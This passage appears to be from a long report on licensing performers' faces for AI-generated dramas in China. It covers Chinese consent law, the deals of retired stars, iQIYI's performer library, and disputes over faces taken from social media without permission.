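The 16- and 17-year-olds on ActID could therefore consent for themselves to having their facial data processed. Dai and Zhou questioned whether they would understand what they were agreeing to, and whether platforms should do more than the legal minimum to explain it. But the licence is also a contract. Under the Civil Code, people under 18 generally need a guardian's approval for contracts unsuited to their age and understanding, unless they are 16 or over and live mainly on their own earnings. A school pupil's permanent licence could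 therefore be invalid without a guardian's approval, even if the pupil's consent to the data processing was valid.

Advance approval of scenes is also legally doubtful. Under Article 23 of the law, a company that passes someone's personal information to another company must first tell that person who will receive it and why, and get their separate consent. A platform cannot name a studio that has not yet chosen the face. If the white list replaces consent when the photographs go to the studio, it seems hard to reconcile with this rule. Asking the licensor to approve each project, as ActID says it does, fits the rule much better.

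### What withdrawal can undo

Article 15 lets people withdraw consent and requires the company to give them a convenient way to do it. A platform that hides the option to close an account and ignores support requests probably makes withdrawing consent difficult too, although closing an account is not quite the same as withdrawing consent. After someone withdraws consent, Article 47 requires the company to delete the information or, if deletion is technically difficult, to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures.

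Withdrawal works best before any studio has downloaded the pictures. At that point, the platform can remove the listing and delete its copies, and no studio has any material to delete.

Suppose a woman licenses her face for a 60-episode serial and withdraws consent after the studio has released 40 episodes. She can demand that the studio delete her photographs and the stored character, and stop generating scenes with her face. The studio would then need a new face for the last 20 episodes, and might seek compensation under the licence.

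The harder question is whether the studio can keep showing the 40 finished episodes. Article 15 leaves processing from before the withdrawal valid, so the studio did nothing wrong by making them. But the law defines processing to include storing, transmitting and publishing information, so she could argue that the studio needs a legal basis to continue showing them. The studio could answer that Article 13 also permits processing necessary to perform a contract with her, and that she granted a permanent licence for this serial.

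She would reply that facial data requires separate consent, whatever the contract allows. This argument is strong for the photographs and the stored character, which the studio uses to reproduce her face. It is weaker for a finished episode, which a court might treat mainly as a use of her likeness under the licence. Withdrawing consent may therefore not take the serial offline. Even if it did, viewers might already have reposted clips that the studio does not control.

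Withdrawal is even less effective once a model has been trained on the face. According to Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, the effects of misuse may continue after withdrawal if the facial data has already been used in training. The developer might have to retrain the model or stop using it, but the licensor would first have to find out that the training had happened. New Claw bans training, but the ban helps only if producers obey it.

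Zheng Wei, a partner at the Beijing law firm Xingye, wants video platforms to check likeness and facial-data permissions before a drama goes online. He told Beijing Daily that generation and model access should stop as soon as a licence expires or the person withdraws. He also said platforms should preserve records of who uploaded, traded and used the face as soon as someone complains. Without those records, the person may not know which studio to ask for deletion.

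## Retired stars license their younger faces

In July 2026 the Chinese games company NetEase released an 87-second AI-generated trailer for its online game *Tianxia*, starring a young Joey Wong (王祖贤, also written Joey Wang). Wong, who was 59 and had retired from acting in 2004, had licensed her youthful appearance for the game. Although the trailer is not a micro drama, it became China's best-known example of a performer licensing a face on narrow terms. Dai Zongqi, by contrast, was offered 500 yuan for a year's use of her face.

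### Joey Wong's licence

Wong became famous as the ghost Nie Xiaoqian in *A Chinese Ghost Story* (1987). According to China Daily's *AI doubles of veteran stars spark debate* (2026), NetEase made the trailer, *Qianying*, entirely with AI, using its own DM Monet tool and a generator from Volcengine. Wong's digital double appears as Nie Xiaoqian and as Bai Suzhen, the white snake of Chinese legend. It also speaks directly to players and ends the trailer as a nine-tailed white fox.

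According to 虎嗅网's *从吴启华到王祖贤，AI肖像授权这门生意没那么简单* (2026), the licence allows three uses: the trailer, a character that the game's software controls, and a costume for players' own characters. NetEase may not use the face outside *Tianxia*. Tang describes the likeness as coming from Wong's twenties and thirties, while Chinese reports give a narrower range, from age 20 to 30, which would still cover both film roles that the trailer recalls.

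Wong's licence specifies the permitted uses, duration and scope, as Joanne Kuai, a media researcher writing for the Lowy Institute, recommends. But a game character can get new lines and scenes for years, so a licence that permits only a few uses can still allow extensive use. Wang Xiaoqi, an entertainment lawyer in Beijing, told the entertainment news outlet Guduo, in an article republished by 虎嗅网, that a performer can keep a continuing right to review AI content and that the contract can set rules for storing and deleting the model data. Whether Wong obtained either is not public.

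Wong did no acting for the trailer, and Su Baili provided the voice. Wong wrote a greeting to players and spoke at the game's anniversary event in Guangzhou on 15 August. China News Service's *王祖贤首次回应“AI形象授权”* (2026) reports that she found the film shocking at first, because watching her hair go from black to white made her feel a lifetime passing. If the white hair was meant to show age, the limit in her licence applied to the source pictures but not to how old the character could look, and a careful contract would cover both.

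Asked why she agreed, Wong said she had not thought about it very much and that a new world needs new things. She added that "we use AI, we are not used by AI". DoNews' *从吴启华到王祖贤，明星为什么愿意把脸“卖”给AI？* (2026) suggests that stars who have spent years chasing unauthorised fakes may also want to set the rules themselves. Licensing makes it clear to companies whom to ask and what to pay for, but it does not stop people who never intended to ask.

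### How reliable is the seven-figure fee?

Neither Wong nor NetEase disclosed the fee. Tang writes that media later reported a three-year deal worth a seven-figure sum, but does not name the outlets. *王祖贤现身广州网易总部代言费多少？* (2026), an AI-written article on the Chinese portal Sina, puts the fee at 2 to 5 million yuan, which it presents as industry speculation. The figure is a guess based on what other stars supposedly charge, so it does not corroborate the earlier reports.

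A seven-figure fee is plausible for a star of Wong's fame. The lowest such fee, 1 million yuan over three years, would be about 333,000 yuan a year, more than 600 times what Dai was offered. But NetEase had also made Wong the game's brand ambassador in June, and she travelled to Guangzhou to promote it. If the reported fee covers that work too, the face alone cost less.

### The response to the trailer

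By early August, *Qianying* had more than 2.98 million views on the video site Bilibili. Many fans left famous lines from Wong's films in the comments. Others thought the double had her features but not her presence, which 潘 (2026) sums up as "form without charm" in *当王祖贤选择“授权”自己*. Some female fans found the fox costume slightly vulgar.

Wang Xiaoqi thinks such complaints have little legal weight. Wong had consented to the use of her face. Under the Civil Code, a company harms someone's reputation only if it lowers their standing through insult or defamation, and disliking a costume is a matter of taste. If Wong herself had disliked it, she would probably have needed a contractual right of approval to get it changed.

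### Four other performers

Wong was not the first older star to appear on screen with a younger face. The productions differ in how much the performer had to do.

| Performer | Production | Younger face | Contribution in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackie Chan | *A Legend*, a cinema film (2024) | Aged 27 | Acted in the film at his real age |
| You Benchang | Micro drama for Hongguo (2025) | His 1980s television role | Artistic direction |
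| Liang Boluo | AI micro drama (2026) | Aged 24 | Approval at each stage |
| Lawrence Ng | AI film (announced 2026) | Aged 20 | No filming |
| Joey Wong | Game advertisement (2026) | Aged 20 to 30 | Promotion, but no filming or voice work |

At the premiere of *A Legend*, Chan joked that the AI character was more handsome than he had been at 27. Audiences found its facial expressions stiff and distracting, and the film did badly with critics and at the box office. The face was probably not the only reason, but the film showed that the public may dislike a star's double even when the star approves of it.

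You Benchang is best known as Ji Gong, an eccentric monk he played on television in the 1980s. In September 2025, when he was 92, Hongguo released *济公之冒牌降龙*, a micro drama that used digital-human technology to recreate the character as he had looked then. You Benchang was its artistic director and a company controlled by his children co-produced it, so he had far more say than an actor who only licenses his face. By August 2026 the serial had 7.27 million plays on Douyin. In June 2026 he also licensed his face and voice for an advertisement because he was too old for a demanding shoot, according to Cover News' *知名演员授权AI数字人脸使用权* (2026).

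Lawrence Ng (吴启华), a 62-year-old Hong Kong actor, announced in late June, while promoting a new drama, that he had licensed his face for an AI film. A production company used his face at age 20 for the lead role. "I didn't have to film anything," he said, according to Inquirer's *Hong Kong star Lawrence Ng sells image rights for AI film*. He was pleased with the footage he had seen. He called the pay considerable but gave no figure.

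*吴启华把20岁的自己卖给AI拍电影 重温男主角的感觉* (哈尔, 2026) reports that the contract limits the use of Ng's face to that one film. Ng joked that he could now earn money sitting down, even with an injured leg. A single-film licence does not provide a steady income, however, so he would need a series of such deals to do that.

### Liang Boluo and the new 51号兵站

Liang's case is the most relevant to micro dramas and the best documented. He starred in *51号兵站* ("Military Depot No. 51"), a 1961 film about Communist agents who smuggled supplies past wartime blockades. In April 2026, aged 89, he licensed his face to a subsidiary of the Shanghai Film Group for an AI micro drama, *新51号兵站*. Its 60 two-minute episodes tell a new story set within 24 hours aboard a passenger ship.

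Liang had turned down advertisements and television appearances for years. Liu Yong, whose company leads the production, said that Liang welcomed this request, invited the producers to his home and asked his daughter to join them in case he misunderstood something. Sina's *梁波罗吴启华王祖贤……以年轻容颜“演”新剧* (2026) reports that the agreement covers only this production. The team had to consult him and get his approval at each step, first on the character and then on costumes, emotional performance and publicity.

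The team took his younger face from the original film rather than photographing or scanning him. This was easier for the Shanghai Film Group, which holds the film, than it would be for an outside company. A performer can license their face but usually doesn't own the copyright in old footage of it, so a studio may need permission from both the performer and the film's owner.

When planning began in mid-2025, the producers meant to combine filmed actors with AI. They switched to AI alone in early 2026, after the models improved. Yu Xin, whose company co-produces the serial, said this cut costs to an eighth of those of a traditional production. That is a bigger saving than most producers report for ordinary serials, though a wartime ship is unusually expensive to film on. Main production was expected to take three to four months, which is slow for an AI serial.

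Yu admitted that a single attempt at a shot rarely gives a good result. The pictures can look artificial and the emotions exaggerated, so the director tested and adjusted important shots many times. In July the producers expected to release the serial within about three months. On 21 November it was still unreleased but was due to appear on television and online at the end of the month, according to 何 (2026), in *播放量超150亿的短剧，诞生在徐汇西岸的一张小小工位*. By then the NRTA had selected it for a programme that promotes high-quality micro dramas.

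### Why stars get better terms

A studio that wants an unknown face for a shopkeeper can choose among thousands, but NetEase needed Wong for its trailer, and only Liang could license the face from *51号兵站*. Such a project loses most of its appeal if the performer refuses, which is probably the main reason stars can insist on licenses limited to one film, one game or a fixed term.

Famous actors also tend to negotiate through experienced teams, while You had his children's company and Liang at least had his daughter beside him. Critic Tan Fei told Cover News that top stars can set clear limits on use and negotiate a share of the income, but newcomers often sign cheap, long or even permanent agreements to get on screen. Wang Xiaoqi has handled cases in which actors were asked to sign AI terms after they had finished filming, when refusing is much more awkward than it would have been for Wong.

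Older stars also risk less by licensing their faces. Wang calls past fame an "idle asset" for someone like Wong, who no longer acts for a living. Wang thinks an AI character uses up an actor's fame without adding to it, however well the production does. That overstates the problem, since the trailer brought Wong more attention than she had received in years. But a young actor benefits more from attention for a performance that could lead to another role.

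A double with an actor's younger face is less likely to compete with the actor for roles. Ng still acts, but a double aged 20 cannot take the parts he is offered at 62. A 25-year-old who licenses her current face creates a double that could play the roles she wants, and even a generous fee might not make up for the work she loses. The actress Qi Wei licensed her likeness for an AI drama in August while still working, so some active stars evidently accept the risk.

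Actors do not always need to be famous to get a narrow licence. The producers of *新51号兵站* also gave single-use terms to the younger actors who supplied faces for other characters. Yao Mengxi, who runs a Beijing company that combines live acting with AI, also signs actors for one drama at a time because their wishes may change. A producer can therefore offer limited terms to everyone at little cost, but little-known actors depend on the producer being willing to do so.

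### Nostalgia and acting

Public reactions to Wong and Ng were fairly warm, and some people called their licences the right way to use AI. DoNews contrasts this with hostility towards wholly invented performers and towards AI licences from stars who are still working. It argues that viewers saw the older stars' doubles as bringing back characters they already loved, so they did not see AI as replacing anyone. This explanation fits Wong and Liang better than Ng. Ng was in his mid-thirties when he played Zhang Wuji, a martial arts hero and one of his best-known roles, so few viewers can have fond memories of his face at 20.

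The appeal of nostalgia may also not last. Guo Yanmin, a professor at the Communication University of China, told China Daily that licensed doubles are worth exploring for sequels and alternative endings of classic works. But the doubles depend on viewers' existing attachment to the stars, and many younger viewers don't know Wong or Ng. Screenwriter Chen Qi warned that companies could exhaust the public's affection for a star or lose control of the star's image.

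A deeper objection is that a licence for a face does not supply what the actor did with it. Liu Yong describes the use of Liang's face as a tribute to his original performance, but the new serial does not reuse that performance. It has a new plot, and the director and the generator determine how the character reacts. Liang's right to be consulted about emotion gives him some influence over this, which Ng does not appear to have had, but his role is still closer to an adviser's than an actor's. Viewers who miss Wong's charm in the trailer are noticing much the same problem.

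### Competition with younger actors

A user of the social network Weibo called the technology "a blessing" for veteran performers, who get fewer roles and could now earn money without a tiring shoot. But the user worried about newcomers and currently popular actors. The lead in Ng's film, for example, is a 20-year-old man, and an actor of about that age could have played him.

*新51号兵站* probably took some work from actors too, because the producers first planned to film part of it. But they might never have remade the film without Liang's face, or if it had cost much more. Yu also thinks doubles could be used in dangerous scenes, such as diving or climbing, which would reduce the risk to actors but could take work from stunt performers.

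Digital doubles of famous actors are unlikely to do as much damage as cheap, anonymous ones. Few retired stars are remembered well enough to carry a production, and their fees may offset part of what AI saves. Guo expects wholly AI-generated actors to be more disruptive in the long term because they do not depend on audiences remembering anyone. Tan joked that "not one frame of AI" could become a selling point, and he wants the authorities to divide work between human and digital actors.

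### Performers who have died

Fans have used AI to "revive" Leslie Cheung and Anita Mui, two Hong Kong stars who died in 2003. Wang Xiaoqi says using a dead performer's likeness without permission is an infringement, even if the fans mean well. But it is hard to find someone who can enforce this rule.

Article 994 of the Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's likeness. If there is no spouse or child and the parents have died, other close relatives may sue. If a performer has no surviving close relatives, nobody can bring such a claim. Wang says public prosecutors could step in if the content offends public morals and causes serious harm, but an affectionate tribute video would be unlikely to qualify.

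A commercial studio that wants to use a dead performer's face also may not be able to buy a licence from relatives, because the portrait right cannot be inherited. A cautious studio should still get their agreement, which would make a lawsuit much less likely. But relatives can only guess whether the performer would have accepted a particular role, whereas Liang could look at his character's costume and refuse.

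## iQIYI's performer library and the first AI dramas with licensed leads

Wong and Liang each negotiated with one company about one production. In April 2026 iQIYI, one of China's big long-form video platforms, announced a standing library of performers that makers of AI dramas could choose from. Within hours, several well-known actors denied any involvement. But by the autumn iQIYI had released AI films that used licensed faces and announced a long AI series with two young leads.

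### The announcement and the denials

The library is part of Nadou Pro, a tool for making film and television with AI. iQIYI launched a trial version on 30 March and opened it for commercial use at its annual conference in Beijing on 20 April (iQIYI, 2026). The tool combines nearly 70 AI agents, programs that each handle a task such as scriptwriting, directing or editing. Users can adapt stories iQIYI owns and work with performers linked to the company.

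Gong Yu, iQIYI's founder and chief executive, told the conference that more than 100 performers had joined the library. According to TechNode's *iQIYI's AI Artist Library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* (2026), the company said it would use authorised "multimodal data" (presumably pictures, video and voice recordings) to build digital avatars of them.

*爱奇艺官宣100多名艺人签约AI艺人库* (2026), a news digest by 每日新闻摘录 on Sina, reports that video from the event shows the presenter naming Yu Hewei, Zhang Ruoyun, Ma Su, Chen Zheyuan and Wang Churan, among others. Zhang Ruoyun's studio said the same day that he had never signed any AI-related authorisation and that its lawyers were following up. Yu's studio issued a similar statement, and representatives of Wang Churan and Li Yitong also denied that either actor had signed anything.

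Gong had also suggested that fully human-made work could become "intangible cultural heritage". AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'* (2026) explains that in Chinese the phrase describes a relic of the past worth preserving. By midday "iQIYI went nuts" was the most discussed phrase on Weibo. Fans accused the company of taking work from human actors, and one asked what warmth would be left in film and literature if all actors turned into AI.

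Gong also argued more broadly that AI would expand the industry. Zhang (2026), in *iQiyi Overhauls Content Strategy With AI-Driven Creator Ecosystem*, reports that Gong expected the number of creators and the amount of content to grow at least a hundredfold. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. This is little comfort to actors, because nearly all of the enormous growth in micro drama output in early 2026 was in serials that needed no cast.

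### iQIYI's reply

iQIYI called the reaction a misunderstanding. "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors," Liu Wenfeng, a senior vice president, told AFP. He said Nadou Pro helped creators and actors make contact more quickly, and that the actor would have to confirm everything, including which drama and which shot.

The company also published two statements, on the afternoon of 20 April and early the next day. In them, it said that joining the library showed only a willingness to work on AI projects, and that each project and each role would need separate negotiation and authorisation, according to Jiang's *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate* (2026). Gong compared this to ordinary casting, in which actors read scripts and choose roles with their agencies, according to Layar Hijau's *iQIYI is developing AI actors using the voices and likenesses*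 (2026).

This explanation is coherent, since an actor can be open to offers without having licensed anything, but it does not explain the names. According to theHive.Asia's *iQiyi responds to Nadou Pro backlash over its AI artist database* (2026), Gong said in an interview that the library did not include the people some media had mentioned. If the digest describes the video correctly, the media got at least some of those names from iQIYI's own presenter. The presenter may have named actors who were still in talks, or iQIYI may have removed some people after they complained. The company insisted that it had listed nobody without their consent. Yicai's reporter found 117 performers in the library on 21 April.

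It is also unclear when performers hand over their data. TechNode's account of the launch suggests that iQIYI planned to build avatars for the library, while Liu's remarks suggest that the library is closer to a contact list. If iQIYI builds an avatar as soon as someone joins, only the company's promise to ask first prevents unapproved use. Li Zhenwu, a Shanghai lawyer, told AFP that once a platform uses an artist's image data for training, the risks of leaks and unauthorised retraining are hard to eliminate. A performer who supplies data only after accepting a role avoids most of that risk until then.

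iQIYI said that by late May, Nadou Pro had more than 10,000 creators and had supported over 100 of the company's own productions. There were about 85 creators for every performer Yicai counted in April. Few creators may want a known face, but if one in ten sent one request a month, performers would receive an average of eight or nine each.

### Licensed faces in the *灵魂摆渡* films

On 22 August, four months after Liu's remark, iQIYI released two AI films that used actors' licensed likenesses. They belong to *灵魂摆渡* ("Soul Ferry"), a fantasy franchise that already included long series, web films and a musical. A third film was to follow, and each runs for more than an hour. The films tell the early history of the three main characters, so the producers needed younger versions of the original actors, Yu Yi, Liu Zhiyang and Xiao Yin.

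The actors licensed their likenesses and recorded the voices themselves, according to 中华网's promotional article *AIGC网络故事片再上新！爱奇艺《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”系列电影8月22日播出* (2026). The team also used motion transfer, which copies movement from one video onto another character. The article does not say who supplied the movement. A trade column on DoNews puts the films' market share above 60 percent during their run but does not specify the market.

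Liu had said only that iQIYI was not "currently" licensing likenesses, so the films do not contradict him, though they show that his description soon went out of date. They are more consistent with the promise of separate approval for each role, because each actor appears as a character they had already played. It is not public whether the actors signed one licence for all three films or one for each. If a series of films counts as one project, "separate authorisation for each project" could cover several hours of new material.

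There is also no public evidence that the actors confirmed every shot. Recording the voices may have given them a chance to see scenes and object, but only if they dubbed finished scenes rather than recording their lines before the team generated the pictures.

### How *不羡鸳鸯只羡仙* was made

On 22 September iQIYI announced *不羡鸳鸯只羡仙* (roughly, "Envy the Immortals, Not the Lovebirds"). Shen Yujie (沈羽洁) and Chen Heyi (陈鹤一) play the leads, and the director is Wei Zheng, best known for the sitcom *爱情公寓* ("iPartment"). Online reports called the series the first wholly AI-generated web drama made with its actors' authorisation, and many readers concluded that Shen and Chen had only licensed their faces and voices.

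Wei denied this. He said the actors had performed in Shanghai and Hengdian in front of an array of more than 100 cameras, and that AI then expanded the production's options for shots, settings and effects. On 24 October Cover News quoted him summarising the method as "real people act, AI draws, people decide".

iQIYI's own description agrees with Wei's. At a company event on 23 September, its chief content officer, Wang Xiaohui, presented the series as the first "very long" AI seasonal drama performed by real people, according to Yicai. It has nearly 40 episodes of 20 minutes each, or about 13 hours in all. Episodes of that length also put it just outside the official definition of a micro drama.

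The actors' work is therefore closer to a film shoot than to the usual sale of three photographs. SETN's *陸推首部「AI真人劇」！網掀兩派論戰* (2026) reports that some viewers asked why people who had acted in the series needed to license their likenesses at all. A production team can use footage from many angles to show a performer from positions where no camera stood, or to place the performance in a new scene. An ordinary acting contract may cover only the footage, so it makes sense to get separate permission for generated images of the actor.

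### One project, one role

*《不羡鸳鸯只羡仙》主演为何授权AI数字分身？* (2026), an AI-written article on Sina, attributes to iQIYI a rule that each licence covers one project and one role. It adds that the agreements set the scope, the length of use and the division of revenue. The article is a poor source, since it also claims that the leads never went on set. But the rule is probably real, because it closely matches what iQIYI said in April about negotiating each project and role separately.

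Under such a rule, Shen's permission would cover her character in this series. iQIYI would have to ask again before using her face for another character, or for the same character in a different production. A second season might or might not require new permission, depending on how the contract defines the project.

Shen and Chen evidently agreed to AI use of their likenesses, but their fees and any right to approve scenes are not public. Wei's phrase "people decide" does not establish that the actors have that right, because those people could be the director and his team.

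### Hostile reactions and the claim to be first

Much of the reaction was hostile. A commentary on 中华网 said the actors had become "vases", a Chinese term for performers who are only there to look good, and that AI characters have empty eyes and lack the spark of a real person. It also pointed out that Shen and Chen had done the work of acting and were still taking abuse for selling their faces. Other viewers welcomed the prospect of fantasy dramas with cheaper effects and no dangerous wire stunts, according to the Sina article. These reactions were to an announcement and publicity material, since the series had not come out when Wang presented it.

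Wei told Cover News that he made the series out of anxiety. He had watched AI permanently change micro dramas within a year and expected the same to happen to films and longer series, so he wanted to find out whether people were still irreplaceable. A series with human performances can test whether AI works well alongside actors, but not whether audiences would accept a series without them.

The claim to be first holds only in iQIYI's narrow version. The series is not wholly AI-generated, and it was not the first AI production with licensed performers. The *灵魂摆渡* films came out a month earlier, and ActID had placed about ten people in AI series by late July. In June 朱 reported that the company Yuxiao Media had already signed six "AI actors", including the livestreamer Han Anran. The series may well be the first very long AI series with human performances, but few productions meet all of those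 conditions.

### Qi Wei and *末日盛夏*

Qi Wei (戚薇), an actress and singer, announced her official digital double on 6 August. The double plays Han Qingxia, the heroine of *末日盛夏* ("Doomsday Midsummer"), an AI-animated drama adapted from a web novel about surviving the end of the world. IT时报's *戚薇真的把自己做成AI了 分身将参演AI漫剧《末日盛夏》* (2026) makes clear that her licence and the drama are part of the same project, though some coverage treats them as separate stories. Qi Wei is the only performer whom reports clearly identify as having licensed a face for the drama.

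Besides contributing her face, she voices Han Qingxia and is one of the drama's producers, according to articles on Sina. The drama was due to appear on Hongguo, so it has no direct connection with iQIYI's library. By 7 August, 6,227 people had signed up there for its release. That is tiny for an app with more than 100 million daily users, though the count covers only the first day or so.

Qi Wei rejects the phrase "selling her face". According to Sina, her side describes a limited licence for this drama alone, with a fixed term, a right of review and consequences for misuse. In an interview covered by Qingdao News' *戚薇称暂不考虑通过AI授权赚钱* (2026), she said she would rather make the first move than have other people take her face. She admitted she had thought about returns, but said she was not seeking to make money from AI licensing for now because the field was too new to have proper rules. Other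 working actors can therefore learn little from her deal about what they could charge.

Viewers objected almost immediately to the trailer's low-angle shots of her double, and she promised to improve the pictures. As a producer with a right of review, she was better placed than most licensors to stop an unwelcome shot. Either she had seen nothing wrong with those shots, or nobody had asked her about them in time. Her right of review did not prevent the complaint, although it probably made the shots easier to change.

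According to an AI-written article on Sina, she also thinks AI acting lacks a real performer's subtlety, but she liked the fight scenes and wants her double to try subjects she could not film herself. Licensing a double for such roles makes sense for an active star because they compete less with her own work.

### What role-by-role approval costs and protects

Producers pay slightly more in fees for role-by-role approval than for a general licence covering many productions. At the prices studios offered Huangfu Moxi, separate fees for using her face in ten serials within a year would total 3,000 to 5,000 yuan, 1,000 to 3,000 more than an annual licence. If each serial cost 100,000 yuan, the extra would be at most 0.3 percent of the combined budget.

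Staff time matters more. At Qidian Interactive's pace of four or five dramas a day, a studio that never reused a face would need 100 to 125 approvals daily. If each took 15 minutes, the studio would need three or four full-time employees just to handle them. Asking only the five or six leads in each drama would mean 20 to 30 approvals a day, which one person could handle.

A studio may also have to wait for an answer. An AI serial can take as little as five days to make, so a one-day wait would add a fifth to the schedule. The studio can avoid most of this delay by asking while it is still working on the script. A refusal at that point also wouldn't waste any footage, because none has been generated yet.

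Producers give up the most on sequels. Once a serial is a hit, the lead can refuse to return or ask for much more money, and viewers will notice a new face. A general licence removes that risk. A producer can also reduce it by agreeing on a second-season fee in advance while leaving the actor free to reject the new script.

Approving each role lets actors avoid the most obvious miscasting and stop working with a studio that treated them badly. It also helps producers, because a signed approval for a named role is much better evidence of consent than a vague clause about "AI content".

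But approving a role does not give an actor control over how the character looks or behaves in a particular scene, as Qi Wei's trailer showed. Having actors confirm every shot, as Liu promised, would give them that control but take a lot of their time. A 13-hour series made entirely of 15-second clips would contain about 3,200 of them. A lead who appeared in half and spent a minute on each would need nearly 27 hours to check them once, before any corrections. Watching a rough cut of each episode would take half as long and show the scenes in context.

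Another remaining objection is that a face licence leaves out the actor's own performance. Guo Yanmin, the Communication University of China professor, told Jiang that an AI-generated work keeps only the actor's face and voice. But the objection applies much less to Shen and Chen if Wei's team kept their acting largely intact.

Actors still need a deadline for deleting their material even if they can approve their roles, and those who perform for this kind of production have more reason than most to insist on one. Recordings from 100 cameras show far more about how Shen and Chen look and move than a few photographs would, so the recordings would be much more useful to anyone making an unauthorised double.

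## The Peach Blossom Hairpin and faces taken from social media

Shen Yujie and Qi Wei agreed to the use of their faces before anyone generated a scene. But in late March 2026, two people accused the makers of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* (*桃花簪*), an AI micro drama on Hongguo, of casting them as villains without asking. The series already had more than 40 million views, according to *Outcry over AI images in drama series*, a China Daily report published by Newsgd.

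### Two people recognise themselves

Christine Li, a 26-year-old model and influencer in Hangzhou known online as Qihai, heard about the series from her fans. In it, a character with her face slapped women and mistreated animals. The character's husband looked like a stylist of traditional Chinese clothing and make-up who uses the pseudonym Baicai. The Star's *When imitation is not the best flattery*, an AFP report, includes both their accounts.

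Li said the makers had clearly used a particular set of photographs she took two years earlier and posted on social media. Beijing Evening News reports that she matched the character, a shopkeeper called Manager He, to a video she made in 2024 about how moles can add to beauty. Baicai had posted pictures of himself in costume on Xiaohongshu. Li and Baicai showed AFP their original photographs and the characters, and its reporters saw a strong resemblance.

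By early April the producer had not confirmed whether it used the photographs. There are so many serials and online pictures that some AI characters will look like real people by accident. But it is much less likely that one serial would accidentally resemble two people who post pictures of themselves, and also reproduce one woman's mole and, according to the bloggers, their outfits and make-up.

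Li felt bewildered, then angry and afraid, and wondered what kind of person would do this. She worried that modelling clients would avoid her because she was "associated with controversy". In November the magazine New Weekly reported that she had lost modelling work because of the series, though it did not say how much. Baicai disliked seeing himself as an "ugly" and "sleazy" character and also feared for his future jobs.

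The series kept running for days after Li and Baicai spoke out, and AFP saw that someone had quietly replaced the disputed characters. The change stopped new viewers from seeing the two as villains, but it also let the series keep the audience it had gained with their faces. Anyone who had not saved the original episodes lost the best evidence.

### The Actors Committee and Hongguo respond

On 2 April the Actors Committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations condemned the unauthorised use of actors' faces and voices in AI productions. It said that labelling a lookalike as AI-generated does not remove liability if people can link it to a specific actor. China Youth Daily reports that the committee told platforms to check permissions, search for and remove existing violations, keep records of them and help victims trace the source.

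The committee is an industry body, not a regulator. It spoke about actors, but neither Li nor Baicai is an actor. Tang calls the outcome of the case a modest victory for actors' rights, but people outside the profession have no comparable organisation to speak for them.

Hongguo announced its sanctions the next day, removing the whole series and barring the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days. It had spent 72 hours reviewing the series after a complaint and found that the producer could not show it had used the material properly, according to TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026).

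This review was much easier on the victims than a lawsuit, because the producer had to prove that it had permission. But the suspension was mild. The producer couldn't upload during it but could still make new serials, and at five days each, it could have had three ready by the time the suspension ended. The sanctions Hongguo announced also didn't take back any money the series had already earned.

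### What Hongguo's removal figures count

In April Hongguo also said it had checked 15,000 works for misused material and acted against 670, or about 4.5 percent. *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) counts the 670 among the 1,718 animated dramas that Hongguo removed in the first quarter. Hongguo's notice, quoted in DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考*, is ambiguous on this point, but the 670 cannot all be removals because Hongguo said it had taken down only most of them.

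Later totals are far larger. The biggest comes from 市象 (2026), in *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战*, which draws on a notice Hongguo published on 17 November.

| Period in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,718 | Animated dramas removed for breaking platform rules | DoNews |
| By 6 April | 670 | Works sanctioned for misused material, out of 15,000 checked | DoNews |
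| The following week | 3,522 | Further works removed | IT时报 |
| By the end of April | Over 10,000 | "Low-quality" AI micro dramas cleared | IT时报 |
| April to October | 43,992 | Works blocked, removed or repaired over suspected likeness violations | 市象 |

The last figure works out to about 6,300 works a month. It covers suspected violations, including works that Hongguo blocked and works that stayed up after repairs, so it is not a count of stolen faces. Some of those works may have had properly licensed casts. Ziming, a producer who spoke to 市象, owns the likeness rights for his characters but still gets warnings when a generated face briefly resembles a celebrity. But Hongguo can easily miss an unknown person's face, so the total may also leave out many people in Li's position.

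Hongguo also says that a free tool it launched in August to let creators check their work before release has blocked more than 90,000 items of material. One serial can contain many such items, so this figure should not be added to the 43,992.

### Li's lawsuit

In April Li planned to sue both the makers of the series and the platform, and she went on to do so. The court has held a hearing, but according to Litchi News she was still waiting for a judgment on 25 November. Baicai had taken no legal action when he spoke to AFP, but he later settled before the hearing, on terms that neither side has made public.

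At the hearing, Hongguo's operator said that it only provides a network service and has an enormous amount of content to review. It also argued that Li is not famous, so it could not have been expected to recognise her in the character. 资讯动态's *七海称脸被AI短剧融进模型大数据 AI短剧里的丑角或反派和自己有80%相似* (2026) reports that the platform also argued that countless people look alike. Li's evidence was photographs of herself from every angle, and the platform responded with pictures of other models and actors who looked very similar to her.

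Li's lack of fame gives Hongguo a reasonable defence for the period before anyone complained. The defence is much weaker after that, because Hongguo knew which character was in dispute and whose face it was said to be. It does not help the producer, which must have known what pictures it used.

The pictures of lookalikes could hurt Li more. Chinese courts ask whether people can recognise a specific person in the character, and her opponents can argue that viewers might equally have recognised someone else. Her best answer is that her fans recognised her and told her about the series. The producer's failure to document its material in April should also help her, because the producer apparently had no records pointing to a different source for the face.

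### The settlement with Ma

Cao describes another dispute from March, over an AI fantasy drama with more than 23 million views. A model surnamed Ma said its makers had used her likeness, and a photographer said they had copied the photographer's make-up design. The platform took the series down after the two complained. They then negotiated a settlement that compensated them for infringement of portrait rights and copyright.

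Ma's case probably involved a different series. Cao discusses *The Peach Blossom Hairpin* by name earlier in the same article, then introduces Ma's case as a similar dispute and gives a lower view count. However, Cao does not name Ma's drama, and several models and costume bloggers accused the makers of *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, so Ma may have been one of them. Either way, Ma's settlement is separate from the case of Baicai, who complained about the use of his own face and had not settled when AFP interviewed him.

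The photographer's involvement may have helped Ma. A portrait claim depends on whether people recognise the face, while a copyright claim depends on whether someone copied a particular creative work. A photographer's original files are good evidence of what that work looked like and when it was made. Li could have a similar copyright claim if the makers copied her photographs closely and she, or a photographer supporting her, owns the copyright.

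### New characters that partly resemble Li

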